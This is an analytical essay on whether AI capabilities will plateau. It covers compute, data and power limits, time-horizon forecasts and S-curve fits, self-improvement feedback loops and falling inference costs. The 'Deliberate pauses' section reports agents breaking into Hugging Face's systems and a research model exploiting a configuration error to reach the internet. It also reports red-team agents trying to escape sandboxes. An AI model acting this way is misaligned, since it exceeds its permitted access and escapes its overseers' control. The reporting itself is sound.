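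The result is better algorithms, which let a developer reach the same quality with less compute or higher quality with the same compute. Researchers measure the combined effect as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. They estimate that efficiency improves about threefold to tenfold a year. If it triples each year while training compute grows fivefold, the formula above gives a gain of 17.6 points a year on the index. Epoch measured 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so either the formula's coefficient of 6.5 is somewhat too high or the inputs have grown more slowly than assumed here.

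Algorithmic progress has its own limits. Researchers may find the easy improvements first, and some components are already close to a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues point out that code already running at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed.

Many improvements also pay off mainly in large models. Gundlach and colleagues, in a 2025 paper that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, put progress in pre-training at 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to explain why this matters. Suppose that capability is

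$$\min(A, T) \cdot T$$

where $A$ is the efficiency of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. Better algorithms help only while $A$ is smaller than $T$. If developers stop adding compute, capability rises to $T^2$ and stays there, however good the algorithms become. This would be a true plateau. Nobody has shown that real training is this extreme, but if it is even partly like this, algorithms are a poorer substitute for compute than they seem.

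### Data

Chinchilla, the best-known scaling law for language models, has separate terms for model size and the amount of training text. Developers get the most from extra compute by increasing both at about the same rate, so the text needed grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers need about 2.2 times as much text each year, but the supply of human-written text grows much more slowly.

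Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites an Epoch AI projection that, under certain assumptions, developers will exhaust the stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data, which AI systems generate, can replace human text in pre-training. Mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster, but the finished model is no better than one trained on human text alone.

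Synthetic data works better in post-training. In a guest essay for the blog Noahpinion, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam explains that in formal mathematics, games and parts of programming, machines can generate unlimited examples and check almost perfectly which ones are correct. Few other kinds of work allow this. Models might therefore keep improving at mathematics after a shortage of human data has slowed their progress on tasks that need judgement.

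Developers can also choose their data more carefully. Stanford HAI cites Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model that it describes as comparable to Grok 4 on several benchmarks with about 90 times fewer parameters. "Comparable" overstates their similarity on one of these benchmarks, a high-school mathematics competition, where Stanford HAI's chart shows Olmo 3 at 78.1% and Grok 4 at 92.7%. Careful selection clearly helps, but it offers limited further gains once a developer has removed the bad text.

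Researchers disagree about how serious a data shortage would be. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, a data shortage would slow algorithmic progress as well. They also cite a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues arguing that most new algorithms let a model learn more from the same data. In that case, algorithmic progress would gradually make up for the shortage.

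### Money and electric power

Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 trillion in five and a half years. Companies can't sustain that growth for a decade unless AI makes the economy much larger.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains why the leading developers still have a few years of fast growth ahead. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips. Its computing power had grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the total and keep quadrupling their compute each year while the total triples, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could hardly grow faster than the chip industry.

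The chip industry can't easily grow fast enough to keep frontier compute quadrupling. Investment in AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product, and it already takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies that lead the construction. To sustain the quadrupling, this investment would have to more than double every year. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, but it can't keep tripling because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year.

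This is a strong argument for a slowdown around the end of the decade, but Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall". Even if spending stopped rising, new chips would add to the stock for years, and the same money would buy better ones. Performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Rising revenue may also postpone the slowdown. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But Epoch thinks this pace is almost certainly unsustainable, and investors still finance most of developers' spending.

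Electric power sets a similar limit. Stanford HAI estimates that AI data centres had 29.6 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, more than twice as much as a year earlier and nearly as much as New York state uses at its peak. Five more years of such growth would bring capacity to about 1,500 gigawatts, nearly fifty times New York's peak. More efficient chips reduce the need for power only gradually, as the computation leading chips do per watt has grown by about 26% a year, or tenfold over the past decade.

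Construction times and local opposition could also slow the growth of compute. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so developers have to commit now to much of their capacity for 2028. Local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Economist figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so a war or natural disaster in Taiwan could halt the growth of compute much more suddenly than a lack of money would.

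### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out how METR's time horizon would respond if compute grew more slowly. It starts from the observation that time horizon and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025.

Let $Y$ be the time horizon, $C$ training compute, $E$ experimental compute and $A$ the efficiency of the algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues make two main assumptions. The horizon depends only on effective compute, $AC$, and researchers improve algorithms at a rate that depends on experimental compute:

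$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra experiments help, and $\beta$ how much harder further improvements become as algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of efficiency:

$$g_A \propto \frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

This rate can only be steady if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so that $\beta g_A = \lambda g_E$, or

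$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

If efficiency gets ahead of this path, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the extra experiments can offset, and progress slows until efficiency is back on the path. When compute grows as fast as it has recently, most of this adjustment takes only months.

Now let the horizon be a power of effective compute, $Y \propto (AC)^{\gamma}$. Its growth rate is $\gamma(g_A + g_C)$. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at the rate $g$, then

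$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

The factors multiplying $g$ are constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. The steady growth of both supports the power law because, given the rest of the model, steady growth in compute could have produced steady growth in the horizon only if $\gamma$ was constant.

### The test on Llama and Qwen models

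The projection depends on $\gamma$ staying constant as compute increases. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in training compute but use the same algorithms. If $\gamma$ is constant, the horizon should rise with compute along a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope in both families.

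The models came fairly close to this over about four orders of magnitude in compute. A single shared slope gave an $R^2$ of 0.906, where 1 is a perfect fit, but the trend flattened at the top. Meta had trained the small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, an amount that is not equally efficient for every model size. When Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, the $R^2$ rose to 0.949.

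Some of the bend remained after the adjustment, and a curve with falling returns fitted even better, with an $R^2$ of 0.972. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and colleagues inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama models less carefully than METR normally does. They don't call the result decisive. It also supports only half of the model, because comparing models with the same algorithms can't show whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress.

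### The projection, and a worked example

Whitfill and colleagues based their projection on OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by the press in September 2025. In this scenario, compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028, and then growth slows. Models reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longest for long tasks because models only reach them after the slowdown has begun.

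With the curved fit, which follows the bend in the Llama and Qwen data, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven. Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative, and the dates depend on spending plans that may change quickly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

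From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every 7 months. At that pace it would double $120/7 \approx 17.1$ times in ten years, growing about 145,000-fold. If compute grows half as fast from the start of the decade, the doubling time becomes 14 months, and the horizon would double 8.6 times in ten years, still growing about 380-fold.

If the growth of compute halved, a four-hour horizon would lengthen to about 1,500 hours by the end of the decade, or nine months of full-time work. On the old trend it would reach nearly 300 years of full-time work. Models would therefore improve much more slowly, but they would not plateau.

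In this model, progress would continue even if spending stayed flat. OpenAI's compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate in the past, so if budgets stopped rising and only the chips improved, by 49% a year, the horizon would also grow by about 49% a year, or roughly 50-fold in a decade.

The horizon would plateau only if compute stopped growing, and even then it would level off slowly. When $E$ is constant, $A^{\beta}$ rises linearly under the equation for algorithms, so efficiency keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. If returns to compute are falling, as the curved fit suggests, all of these numbers are too high, and a smaller slowdown in compute growth would be enough to produce a near-plateau.

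### Whether AI systems could replace the missing inputs

Whitfill and colleagues' model does not include AI systems that do research. When they added human researchers as a second input, halving compute growth cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the number of skilled people grows slowly, whereas a company can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow. The main reply to every limit described so far is therefore that AI systems could do the research themselves, which is the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion.

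The word for this loop is recursive self-improvement, but people use it for very different things. Cunningham and colleagues instead give a condition under which AI systems could keep progress accelerating with no growth in human labour or compute:

$$r \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1$$

Here $r$ is the percentage by which algorithms improve, in the long run, when research effort rises by 1%, and $\varepsilon$ is the proportion by which one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort. The 6.5 is the slope from the first formula, assuming that better algorithms raise the index as much as extra compute does. If the product is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one. Below 1, the rounds get smaller and progress fades unless people keep adding other inputs.

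Cunningham and colleagues set $r$ at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The condition then holds if $\varepsilon$ is above $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

They compare two Anthropic models to see how close the industry is to this threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In a later Anthropic survey, the company's engineers said that AI had made them about four times as productive. Since $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$, productivity rose about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold. At 15% per point, the same 16 points would have made them about nine times as productive.

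The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineers don't speed up research by the same factor when they still have to wait for experiments. But the threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list, but don't use, an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. At that rate, with the same growth in inputs, $r$ is about 2, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. But research effort may have grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

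Naam is more sceptical and thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is 2% to 4% per point, which would make the loop roughly three to seven times too weak, a range that overlaps Naam's. Most of the disagreement between the two estimates could therefore come from how much one believes Anthropic's engineers.

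A loop below the threshold can still greatly amplify improvements that come from outside it. At 9% per point, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to reach the threshold. Each outside improvement then leads to a second one 60% as large, a third 36% as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original. At 3% per point, the total is only 1.25 times. A strong loop below the threshold makes a plateau less likely while compute and human effort are growing slowly, but it can't prevent one if they stop growing.

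### How much research AI systems do now

The best evidence on actual research work comes from the developers, and it is mixed. Naam reports OpenAI's figures for tasks its models did for its own researchers from January to July 2026. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Naam puts the 80% time horizon on this work at about 15 minutes, compared with three hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. July's results were about the same as the seven-month average.

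Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. The lack of improvement by July is also hard to interpret, because researchers may give harder tasks to better models. Still, the gap is large enough to make forecasts of automated research based on METR's horizon look doubtful.

Anthropic's automation index points towards faster change. By Anthropic's count, its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised the work. As Naam notes, AI took part in or led more than 90% of the tasks on Anthropic's chart but completed none of them autonomously. Anthropic has also found no sustained twofold acceleration so far. AI could do a much larger share of the work without speeding up progress much if the remaining work takes most of the time.

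The most important open question is probably whether that remaining work includes experiments. If an AI researcher still needs the same experiments as a person, thousands of extra researchers will mostly wait for chips, and Whitfill and colleagues are nearly right to count only compute. If better researchers can learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments, the loop could continue after growth in compute slows. Cunningham and colleagues cite an attempt to estimate how well labour can replace compute, but it was inconclusive.

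AI may also speed up only some parts of the research. Suppose that training consists of two processes whose costs add up, and AI improves only the second. Overall efficiency $A$ then follows

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

If the two processes use equal resources at the start, cutting the second one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Progress would be very fast for a while, then stop at $A_1$ until somebody improved the first process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They think it is more likely in work whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, than in designing new kinds of model.

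Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds another limit, the time each round of self-improvement takes. Some equations for self-improvement reach infinity at a finite date, but Ord shows that this requires the time per round to shrink towards zero. If every new model takes at least six months to train and test, a decade contains at most 20 rounds, however much each achieves. He expects that very fast growth would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the rounds, and it might turn out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. A plateau by the mid-2030s could therefore also follow an intelligence explosion, at a level far above today's.

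Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the researchers behind these models, write in a METR research note (2026) that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration, because they don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming. Current estimates suggest that AI research is not yet self-sustaining, but the estimates are too rough to support a plateau forecast that depends on the feedback loop staying weak for ten years.

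### Deliberate pauses

Developers could also stop on purpose. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for caution: the company's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that the upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety rules. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, TIME, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety.

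A second pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found and cut off internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* set out the new arrangements, which include offline environments for training and evaluation.

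At 14 index points a year, an 11-day pause delays about 0.4 points of progress. A pause this short has no effect on a ten-year forecast, but it shows that a leading developer will stop training when it thinks it has lost control of a model. More serious incidents could lead to longer pauses.

Some industry leaders want frontier AI development to slow down. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and international cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Neither of them proposed stopping permanently.

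A deliberate plateau would require an agreement among all the leading developers, including those in China, because otherwise the frontier would move to whoever continued. The agreement would have to last for years. It would also have to cover chips, because companies that kept building data centres during the pause would end it with far more compute, and model quality could then catch up quickly. And it would have to cover training as well as release. If developers agreed only to withhold their best models, customers would see a plateau while the companies' internal models kept improving.

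## Whether the measurements already show a plateau

Neither METR's time horizon nor the Epoch Capabilities Index leveled off through the first half of 2026. Both should show a plateau in frontier quality if one had begun, because neither is capped at 100%. But a curve that is about to flatten can look the same as one that will keep rising for another decade, so the lack of a plateau so far is weaker evidence about the 2030s than it seems.

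### Why early data do not reveal a ceiling

The usual model of growth that levels off is the logistic curve, which people also call a sigmoid or S-curve:

$$y(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ the early growth rate and $t_0$ the date of the inflection, when the curve stops getting steeper and begins to flatten. At the inflection, $y$ is exactly half of $K$. Long before it, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so

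$$y(t) \approx K e^{-rt_0}\, e^{rt}$$

which is plain exponential growth. From data in this early stretch a researcher can estimate $r$ and the product $Ke^{-rt_0}$, but not $K$ itself. A much higher ceiling with a later inflection produces the same early curve.

Two growth curves can start out following the same exponential $E$ but have ceilings of 10 and 100. A curve with ceiling $K$ then equals $E/(1 + E/K)$. When the lower curve reaches 0.5, the higher one is at 0.524, less than 5% above it. When the lower curve reaches its inflection point at 5, the higher one is at 9.1.

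METR (2026) estimates that its time horizons could be off by about a factor of two in either direction, and by more for the newest models. A single measurement therefore couldn't distinguish these two curves, even at the lower curve's inflection point. Several measurements together can distinguish them better, and METR adds that comparisons between models are slightly more accurate than the individual values.

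The flattening can also come quickly. If $E$ doubles every four months, the lower curve takes about 17 months to get from 0.5 to 5, and about another year to reach 9. A series that looks exponential today could therefore be nearly flat in two and a half years, but the same data would fit a far higher ceiling just as well. Partly for this reason, METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its data. METR explains on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that with only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings.

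### A fitted curve that bends in June 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the most developed statistical case that growth in AI capabilities has already passed its inflection point. It fits a single logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 models, each the best available when it was released, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had fitted a logistic curve in its original study and found an inflection point far in the future. With newer data, Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025.

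They then proposed a second model, in which the time horizon $h$ is a product of two parts:

$$h = \gamma_1\, B(t)\,\big[1 + \gamma_2\, R(t)\big]$$

$B$ is the ability of the base model, and $R$ is the quality of its reasoning, which counts only for models trained to reason. Both follow S-curves. $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are constants. In the fit, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning reaches its own on 6 June 2026.

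The story behind this model is plausible. More data and larger models improved base ability quickly until the cost became prohibitive. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and a new technique tends to improve fastest just after its introduction. The product of two factors can look exponential even as one levels off and the other takes over, because their growth rates add up. Ge and colleagues prove a simplified version of this for any number of S-curves with evenly spaced inflections. Growth slows as each curve levels off and stops after the last. They therefore expect a plateau unless a third technique brings gains as large as reasoning did, and they leave it to people who know the field to judge how likely that is.

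The paper acknowledges several weaknesses. It tests every curve on the same data used to fit it, and the curves have more adjustable parameters than METR's straight line on a logarithmic scale, which makes a close fit easier. The curves have only two components, although many other things improved over the period. Nobody has shown that base ability and reasoning multiply.

Ge and colleagues' comparison of errors is also unfair to the exponential, as they acknowledge. The average squared error was 27 for their single S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But they fitted their curve to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm. An error of five minutes hardly matters for GPT-5, whose horizon was over two hours, but it is nearly the whole horizon of GPT-4. The last few models therefore determine the shape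 of a curve fitted in minutes.

Ge and colleagues say that continued exponential growth remains plausible and that they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. *Position*, a version for the 2026 ICML conference, has a firmer title, "Are Not Increasing Exponentially" in reference to AI capabilities, though they still say in the abstract that they are not making a rigorous forecast.

### What METR measured afterwards

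A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so METR's values from around June 2025 give a rough ceiling for the single S-curve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists o3 at 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 at 109 minutes in July 2025 on the old task set, which Ge and colleagues used. Doubling these gives a ceiling of about 190 to 220 minutes.

| Model | Release | Horizon on old tasks (minutes) | Horizon on new tasks (minutes) |
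|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | about 720 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was already above the ceiling when the paper appeared. METR had published its value seven weeks earlier, but the model isn't among the 15 in the paper. That value alone would have been weak evidence against the S-curve, because METR's interval on the old tasks ran from 110 minutes to 21 hours. Opus 4.6 is much harder to reconcile with the curve. After correcting a statistical mistake that had inflated recent values, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts that model at about 12 hours, more than three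 times the ceiling. The change of tasks can't explain a gap this large, because the biggest upward revision for any model was GPT-5's 55%, and a ceiling 55% higher would still be below six hours.

The second model did little better. Its projection stays close to METR's old trend, a doubling every seven months, until July 2026. Starting from 173 minutes in November 2025, that trend reaches only about six hours by July, but Opus 4.6 had already reached twice that by February.

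*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mocks the timing because the next model was far from the projected curve. The failed forecast is strong evidence against an inflection in June 2025 but only weak evidence against the underlying argument, because anyone can fit a new S-curve with a later inflection to the longer series. For the reason given above, the data will rarely rule that curve out.

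Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's data from early 2026: an exponential, two curves that can grow faster than exponentially, and one with a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. On average, the exponential reaches tasks that take a person a month in September 2028 and the fastest of the others reaches them in November 2027, while the curve with a ceiling almost never does. One of the curves could bend in either direction, and it bent upwards. The data therefore show no sign of slowing, but they give almost no information about whether there is a ceiling.

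### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids the main weakness of the S-curve fits by testing each curve on data that wasn't used to fit it. Epoch's researchers fitted eight candidate curves to the results up to a cutoff date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the test. They did this in April 2026 for four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming.

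Progress had accelerated on the first three. The best predictions came from a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI doesn't commit to a precise growth rate.

None of the eight candidates has a ceiling, so the test couldn't have favoured an S-curve. It could still have detected a slowdown, because one candidate was a pair of lines, the second of which could have been flatter than the first, and another was a single line that could have become steeper or flatter at a break.

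WeirdML was the exception. A single straight line predicted its results best, which means steady progress without acceleration or a plateau. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so it is closer than the others to the fixed, minimal set-up that defines model quality. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't concentrated their recent training on working under such restrictions. It also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

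The three accelerating measures cover mostly programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. In other kinds of work, progress may be slower, and performance differs. A follow-up study by METR found similar horizons for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Quality could level off in one kind of work years before it does in another.

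The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores about 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. A two-year average would hide a very recent change, since two flat months at the end would lower it by only about a twelfth. There is no sign of a plateau that began before 2026, which would be clearly visible.

The measured growth rate of METR's time horizon depends on the start date. The doubling time is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, which correspond to growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. The rate also depends on the choice of tasks, since the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old tasks.

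*METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth, not a plateau, in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning will already use a sizeable share of compute and developers can no longer scale it up as quickly.

### The top of METR's scale

METR's chart couldn't show a plateau in the time horizon that began in the summer of 2026, because the plateau would have to appear where the series is least informative. METR added the last model on the chart, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned on the chart at the same time that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

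The difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. The new set has 31 tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the old one, but METR has timed people on only five of them and relies on estimates for the rest. Even for Opus 4.5, the interval on the new tasks runs from under three hours to about twelve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the set as "now nearly saturated".

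In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian published the most thorough statistical critique, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relation from the results. They found that it is close to linear over most of the range, but that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for the models.

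The same multiple of the horizon is therefore a larger improvement at some lengths than at others. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This mainly affects GPT-4-era models, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes, and if anything it makes the later gains more impressive.

Nguyen and Fithian say they do not dispute the exponential growth on METR's chart. Their statistical model, which uses human time to help estimate each task's difficulty, also gives every AI model an ability score. When they plotted these scores without converting them into a time horizon, the scores matched METR's series almost perfectly after rescaling ($R^2$ = 0.996). The scores behave like the logarithm of the time horizon. This explains why the Epoch index, which is built in a similar way, can rise in a straight line while the horizon in hours grows exponentially.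 The straight line doesn't mean that progress is slower on the Epoch index.

Their result matters more for the future, because nobody knows how difficulty changes with length for tasks that take several days or weeks. If difficulty rises steeply, the horizon could almost stop growing even while models keep improving at their old rate. If difficulty stays flat, the horizon could jump with little real improvement in the models. So when METR or somebody else builds a set of longer tasks, an apparent plateau in the first results may come from the tasks rather than the models.

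### Flat lines with other causes

The problem is more familiar on ordinary tests, where scores flatten as they near the maximum. A harder test restores room for improvement, but it has no past results, and several model releases may pass before it shows a trend. According to *Interpreting the METR time horizons post*, tests now saturate so quickly that they have been of little use for forecasting later models. Nobody has yet written tests hard enough for the models of 2035, so their scores can't be predicted.

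METR's formula shows how easy tasks hide progress. With a slope of 1, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is simply

$$P = \frac{h}{h + t}$$

Suppose the horizon $h$ grows from 200 minutes to 800. On ten-minute tasks, the success rate goes from 95% to 99%, which many users won't notice. On ten-hour tasks, it goes from 25% to 57%.

The AI Index found that rival firms' results on professional tests have converged. This is not evidence of a plateau either, because rivals can catch up whether or not the leader is still improving. A plateau would show in the leader's own scores over time, and those have kept rising on the Epoch index.

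The best candidate for a real plateau is in OpenAI's data on tasks its models did for its researchers in the first seven months of 2026, which Naam reads as flat. Saturation can't explain the flatness, because the models still failed at many of the longer tasks. July's agreement with the seven-month average is also informative, because if the success rate had risen by one point a month, July would have been three points above the average.

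However, the success rate would stay flat if researchers gave harder tasks to better models, since in the formula above $P$ stays the same if $h$ and $t$ both double. OpenAI groups tasks by length, but this removes only part of the effect. Moss found in METR's data that tasks of equal length can differ widely in difficulty. Seven months is also too short to show that the models themselves have stopped improving. OpenAI could test this by giving its old and new models the same sample of past research tasks.

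### Earlier claims that progress had stalled

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in an essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", that making models larger would not give them real understanding or make them trustworthy. The title was wrong as a prediction about measured capability. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and METR's time horizon grew about 200-fold in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6.

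The complaint about reliability has held up better. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes, compared with about five hours at 50%. In the discussion below Moss's analysis, other ways of calculating the 80% figure give results from about 5 to 110 minutes. Models now do much longer tasks than in 2022, but they still fail unpredictably on tasks far shorter than their 50% horizon.

Doubts arose again in November 2024, when Sutskever said that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Ge and colleagues recall that many researchers at the time believed capabilities were reaching a plateau. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May, had a time horizon of about 9 minutes on METR's old tasks. A year after Sutskever's remarks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 173 minutes.

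Yet Sutskever was largely right that returns from pre-training were slowing. In Epoch's test, models without reasoning improved only a third to half as fast as reasoning models, and Ge and colleagues date the inflection in base ability to the month he spoke. OpenAI's decision to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and to put more of it into post-training, is also consistent with slower returns from pre-training. Those who inferred that models would stop improving overlooked reasoning models, which were already available.

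GPT-5 set off the third wave in August 2025. The New Yorker published an article by Cal Newport headed "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", and The AI Frontier later judged that models were changing more slowly. On METR's old tasks, however, the horizon had grown from o3's 94 minutes to GPT-5's 138 in under four months. That is a doubling in about seven months, which matches the long-run trend. Six months later the horizon was about 12 hours.

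Many critics compared GPT-5 with the expectations that its name and OpenAI's publicity had raised. The large gains since 2024 have also come mostly in mathematics and programming, so a critic who used the model for letters and summaries could be right that it had improved little for that work.

Even people who expected rapid progress have sometimes underestimated it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes forecasts for the year that a METR researcher made on 14 January. A month later, the researcher already felt that those for software engineering were "much too conservative".

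*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* places the AI episodes in a longer history of people predicting plateaus too early. United Nations demographers repeatedly projected that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters that the growth of solar power would stop, but both trends continued. The essay also cites a real plateau in the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one.

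For a trend whose causes are unknown, the essay recommends a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, under which a process will typically last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If rapid AI progress began in 2019, the chance that the trend ends within $x$ more years is

$$1 - \frac{7}{7 + x}$$

For two years this gives 22%, the essay's own figure, which is a fair answer to anyone sure that the trend is about to bend. For ten years it gives 59%. The rule is crude, and the author admits not knowing what it means for AI. A trend can end in a slowdown or an acceleration as well as a plateau. But anyone who uses the rule to dismiss a plateau next year should also expect the present trend to break before the mid-2030s.

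## Why a given level of capability gets cheaper to run

In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science, at a cost of about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold drop. These figures come from *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* summarises the report in detail.

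The third claim of the forecast needs such falls to continue for ten years, but some of their causes can only happen once. Suppose a provider pays $c$ for one arithmetic operation, the model does $k$ operations per token, the task takes $n$ tokens, and the provider keeps a share $m$ of the price as profit. Then

$$\text{price of a task} = \frac{c \times k \times n}{1 - m}$$

Each cause of cheaper AI changes one or more of these four numbers.

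### Cheaper computation

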